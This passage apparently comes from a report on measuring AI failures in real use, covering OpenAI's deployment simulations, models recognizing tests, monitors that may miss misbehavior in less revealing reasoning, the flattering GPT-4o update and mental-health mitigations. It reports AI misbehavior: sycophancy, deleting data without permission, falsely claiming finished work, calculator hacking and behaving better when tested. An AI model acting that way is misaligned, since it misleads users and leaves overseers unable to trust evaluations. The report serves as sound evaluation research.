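The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's. They have since changed this. Removing personal information may also have distorted some rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says this step may lead the judge to flag fabricated facts where there are none, and may do so more often for one model than for another.

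Making a simulation more realistic doesn't improve every forecast. In the card published with GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means 46.6 failures per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast in April was 36.5, further from the real rate of 63.4.

Changes in what people wrote mattered less, but failure rates also varied considerably while the same model was in use. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. (OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, which accounts for an unknown part of the variation.) A company that compares real traffic from the weeks before and after adding a safeguard could therefore easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the safeguard. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating with the most recent conversations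 available.

By July 2026, the simulated environment seemed better. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehavior. This comparison measures only the gap between A and B. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version of its measurement software and rerunning it on the new traffic.

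Simulation can also uncover kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. An automated search of the simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, a search of 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, but this assumes the search catches every behavior that appears at least ten times. Their evidence for that assumption is that the search found one fairly common behavior in retrospect.

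### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, so a test may understate its failures in real use. To measure how recognizable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9–100% of conversations from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. Obvious signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified were from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

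A model may recognize a test when asked without thinking about it while working, so the researchers also searched written reasoning for signs that the models suspected a test of their alignment. They found such signs in 26.8% of conversations from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer), 1.2% of those from tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real traffic. Among the tests for scheming, the rate ranged from zero in several to 44% in one about sabotaging safety research.

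A comparison between two versions of a model can be misleading if one is better at recognizing that a prompt is a test. Suppose both versions fail on 20% of high-risk conversations in real use. If the old version recognizes none of the written test prompts, while the new version recognizes half of them and answers all of those safely, the measured failure rate will fall from 20% to 10%. The evaluator would report a 50% reduction in failures, even though the failure rate in real use had not changed.

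This is a strong reason to build a high-risk set by oversampling real conversations instead of writing new ones. A model processes one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect that the evaluator has included more crisis conversations than usual. However, the evidence is indirect, because the conventional tests in the study covered scheming, cheating, programming and mathematics, not messages from people in distress. The study also did not include OpenAI's own challenging prompts, which come from real traffic and so should be harder to recognize as tests than written ones.

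Newer models detect tests more often. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found signs of test awareness in 41% of the model's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehavior in its tests substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Simulating an agent's tools

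Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and uses websites. An evaluator can't let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge the real session and the simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

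OpenAI has used the method on later models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the simulation to predict that the model would more often take actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

OpenAI ran its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same 54,218 coding tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were flagged for both models, but McNemar's statistic would be at least 13.5 whatever the overlap, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

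Test awareness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so starting from real conversations did not fully hide the simulation. When OpenAI kept only tasks on which neither model showed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%, which suggests that stated awareness does not explain the result.

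The other possibility is that the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehavior. It judges replies partly by the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's does. If the monitor caught all of Sol's severe failures but only half of Astra's, the true counts would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. People would have to check a sample of unflagged replies from both models to find out.

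### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

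In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared forecast failure rates with real ones across five models and 19 categories, and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are far too rough to measure the effect of a mitigation that halves a failure rate. Sheahan and Carroll also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although none of the original WildChat conversations could have contained it.

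Tests built from WildChat conversations are worst at predicting failures that involve tools or long tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it never did. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work than in the others. The average error for all eight misbehavior categories was only a factor of 3.6, so the 37-fold ratio probably comes from unadjusted rates, which can be extreme when a sample contains almost no failures.

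Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the judge worked without it, the average error for misbehavior rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a judge can hardly tell from the reply alone that a model was less sure than it sounded.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which do not share their private traffic with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

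That agreement is surprising, since most WildChat conversations are ordinary and Petri's scenarios are not. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgment about when to refuse. If so, neither overall score would be good evidence about a rare and serious harm. GPT-5.4's measured rate of self-harm failures, for example, is 0.4 per 10,000 replies. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

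The accuracy of the WildChat forecasts is known only for OpenAI's models, earlier versions of which wrote the original replies in WildChat. Other developers could measure the accuracy for their own models by replaying WildChat and comparing the results with their private traffic, without releasing any user's conversation.

### Harms too rare for a random sample

Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Sample size is also a problem for much more common harms. At GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm, it would take about 810,000 replies per version to produce the 30 failures needed to detect a 60% reduction. The earlier models' samples were all less than a third of that size.

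The researchers suggest stratified sampling with weights as a remedy, but they have not yet tried it in a deployment simulation. If a classifier flagged 1% of conversations and these contained 90% of the self-harm failures, the failure rate among flagged conversations would be 333 per 100,000. A sample of about 9,000 flagged conversations would then produce the 30 failures needed to test the safeguard.

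Measuring prevalence would still take a large sample of the unflagged conversations. If the evaluator simulated 100,000 of them and found no failures, the true failure rate among them could be as high as 3 per 100,000, almost as high as the measured rate for all traffic.

Stratified sampling also can't help with failures that no past conversation could trigger. If a new model can make purchases or control a computer for the first time, people will ask it for things they never asked the old one. For such cases, Williams and colleagues recommend adversarial testing and other methods designed for rare, severe harms. Until real use begins, written scenarios are the only prompts available.

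## What three updates to OpenAI's models show

Good sampling helps only with behavior that someone has decided to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had a problem none of its release tests covered.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account of the episode.

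Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed prompts, and the results generally looked good, especially on behavior. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the updated model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later admitted that this was a mistake. Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that the biggest error was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

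A larger A/B test would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. People often like flattery, so more sycophancy looks like an improvement on these measures. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers rated chatbots' replies higher when the replies endorsed their behavior. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, so the A/B test partly measured whether the training had achieved its aim.

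The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. An evaluator who has tested a mitigation on its own should therefore test it again in the version users will receive.

After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI began testing for sycophancy before releases. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. For GPT-5, released that August, it measured sycophancy both on fixed prompts and in a random sample of live replies. It had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward, and it does not specify whether the same scorer graded the tests. If so, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to write replies that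 this scorer rates well.

### One mitigation measured in several ways

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. The results are the fullest public example of measuring one mitigation in several ways. OpenAI estimated how much the update reduced the share of replies in real traffic that fell short of its guidelines. It also ran the August 15 and October 3 versions on challenge sets of more than 1,000 conversations for each of three areas. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

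| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Such messages in a random 100,000 | about 10 | about 50 | about 30 |
| Fall in failures in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Compliance on the challenge set, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
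| Fall in failures on the challenge set | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Number of replies in the clinicians' comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Agreement between clinicians (one range for all areas) | 71–77% | 71–77% | 71–77% |

The percentage reductions in failures on the challenge sets follow from the compliance scores. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% of replies, a drop of 65 percentage points, or 89% of the original rate.

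A random sample of ordinary size would probably have contained too few failures to detect the improvement. If the August version had failed on a fifth of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, 100,000 random messages would have produced about two failures. Detecting a 65% reduction takes about 25 failures from the old version, which would require about 1.25 million random messages per version.

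### Why the reductions differ

For psychosis and mania, the reported reduction is 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the measurement. The figures differ partly because the clinicians compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the other two figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5.

The 39% and the 65% could both be correct, even on the same prompts with the same judge. The August version would then have failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o (0.61/0.35). That is possible, since OpenAI had reported that the main GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o on several kinds of disallowed content. But OpenAI published no clinicians' ratings of the August version, so outsiders can't check.

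OpenAI's choice of prompts also tends to exaggerate improvement, partly through regression to the mean, because it built the challenge sets around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The exact scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are consistent with this. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the two new sets, for mental health and emotional reliance, but by only 47% and 44% on two existing self-harm sets. However, the new sets may cover the behavior that the update improved most.

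Failures also fell by 56% and 58% on two sets about sexual content, which OpenAI does not list among the update's aims. Some of the improvement on self-harm may therefore come from other differences between the August and October versions.

The definition of a failure may differ too. OpenAI's announcement reports a compliance score of 77% on self-harm for the August version, while the addendum reports 87.4% on one self-harm set and 80.5% on the other. No weighted average of the addendum's scores can be as low as 77%, so the documents must use different prompts or standards. The announcement's score measures how often replies comply with OpenAI's desired behavior, while the addendum's scores measure how often replies contain nothing its policies disallow.

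The judges also differ. A model graded the challenge sets using the same guidelines OpenAI had used to train the new version. Clinicians are a more independent check, although members of the same network also wrote ideal replies for OpenAI.

Disagreement among clinicians can make a reduction in the failure rate look smaller than it is. Suppose two clinicians agree 74% of the time, and each is as likely to misjudge a good reply as a bad one. Each is right about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.74. If the true failure rate fell from 40% to 8%, a reduction of 80%, they would measure a fall from about 43% to 21%, a reduction of roughly half.

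The clinicians' sample was also small. The counts for the three areas add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's total of "more than 1,800" replies, so the 677 replies on psychosis and mania probably come from both models. If half came from GPT-4o and it failed on 40% of those, the 95% interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. The differences between the three areas could easily be due to chance.

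The traffic figures come closest to measuring harm in use, but OpenAI does not describe a randomized comparison. For self-harm, it attributes the fall to both the new model and additional safeguards. Ordinary variation could also have contributed, since OpenAI's later work on deployment simulation found that failure rates often varied more from week to week than between releases.

The traffic figures also depend on a system that finds the sensitive conversations. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations. The figures leave out failures in conversations the system misses, and the model may be especially likely to overlook distress in those.

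### What the published numbers leave out

The most important missing number is the absolute failure rate before and after the update. Suppose the August version failed on half of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania. A 65% reduction would then lower the rate from 5 to 1.75 failures per 100,000 total messages. If that version failed on 5% of them, the same reduction would lower the rate from 0.5 to 0.175, and the update would prevent a tenth as many failures.

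Even this calculation assumes that the reduction applies to all such messages, but OpenAI reports it for "challenging conversations" about mental health and does not give their share of traffic. The challenge sets can't supply the missing rate because they do not represent average traffic.

Readers also can't calculate a confidence interval for the traffic reductions, because OpenAI does not report how many conversations it graded. Nor does it report a failure rate per user or a measure of over-refusal. On the addendum's test of general knowledge, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%, but that test doesn't measure whether the new version reacts too cautiously to people who mention sadness or a past crisis.

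Counting by message or reply can also miss gradual harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, argues that risk often builds over days or weeks. Some harms, such as withdrawal from other people, can occur even when no single reply is overtly unsafe.

OpenAI's later announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), also omits the starting rate. It reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this is a relative increase, a rise from 20% to 30% would reduce failures by only 12.5%, while a rise from 60% to 90% would reduce them by 75%.

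OpenAI later published absolute failure rates with its deployment simulations, but those rates are for its reasoning models and do not supply the missing rates for the October update to GPT-5 Instant.

### Tests built from incidents

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods after the model behaved in unwanted ways that the release tests had not captured. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from the failures it had observed, improved the model, and restored limited access. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behavior in use, and it saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

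OpenAI gives no numbers for either result. If the model had completed 300 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. After 30,000 sessions without one, the limit would be 0.01%. OpenAI also changed the model's training and added a monitor, so outsiders can't tell how much the incident-based tests contributed.

Outside researchers can build such tests from published cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. The researchers then simulated conversations with four models, including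 GPT-5. A smaller GPT-5 model judged that 37% of the graded replies made harm more likely.

That figure combines all four models and covers only conversations designed to move toward a crisis, so it does not measure prevalence. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation. Because 120 scenarios come from each case, the set contains less information than 2,160 independent scenarios would. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within each case would give a design effect of 12.9, making the set equivalent to about 167 independent scenarios.

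Tests built from incidents are most useful for checking whether a known failure has returned. A set based on the April update could detect another rise in sycophancy, but would probably miss a fault nobody had yet observed.

### How much one company's reports can establish

The April update shows that a model can do well on fixed tests, please users in an A/B test and still have a serious fault. OpenAI's account is credible partly because the company had little to gain from admitting this. But one case can't show how often such failures occur. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, and readers don't know how many others had faults that nobody measured.

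Reports of success need more caution, because a company chooses what to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* reports that Adler called the prevalence figures in OpenAI's October announcement a "great first step" but objected that the company gave no rates from earlier months for comparison. Earlier rates would be useful, but these figures count signs of distress in users, so they could change with the mix of users even if the model's replies did not. The model's failure rates in both periods would be better evidence about the mitigation.

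Platformer observed that the clinicians had disagreed as much as 29% of the time and that a 39–52% reduction left OpenAI with a way to go. It also asked for updated data within a year on whether the harms had become rarer. (The column's author discloses that a partner works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.)

Journalists' cases have the opposite bias, because reporters look for harm. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk. These cases show how severe the harm can be, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

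Two rates can also be close without measuring the same thing. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* estimates a prevalence of 0.013% from medical records and describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures, including the 0.01% of messages. But the 0.013% is a share of patients, so neither figure confirms the other.

Independent tests offer better support. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model played a trusting user easily drawn into conspiracy theories or delusions. In ChatGPT's ordinary interface, human graders gave GPT-5 a 69% lower score than GPT-4o for harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions. Through the API, which software developers use, the score was 85% lower. An evaluator who tests only through the API may therefore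 measure a different improvement from what users experience.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October API results for GPT-5 with results from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviors scored about ten times as high as helpful behaviors such as disagreeing with a delusion. By October, helpful behaviors scored much higher than harmful ones. The timing fits OpenAI's October 3 update, but the researchers do not attribute the change to it, and 14 openings are a small sample.

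Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that an MIT lab tested OpenAI's new model and found it significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still weak when users felt addicted to chatbots. That problem is close to emotional reliance, where OpenAI's own challenge set showed the largest improvement.

In September 2026, OpenAI released an open test set developed with more than 80 mental health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, which left a gap in what developers knew about the full range of mental health conversations. Outsiders can run this set on any model they can access, but only OpenAI can measure how often ChatGPT fails in its private traffic.
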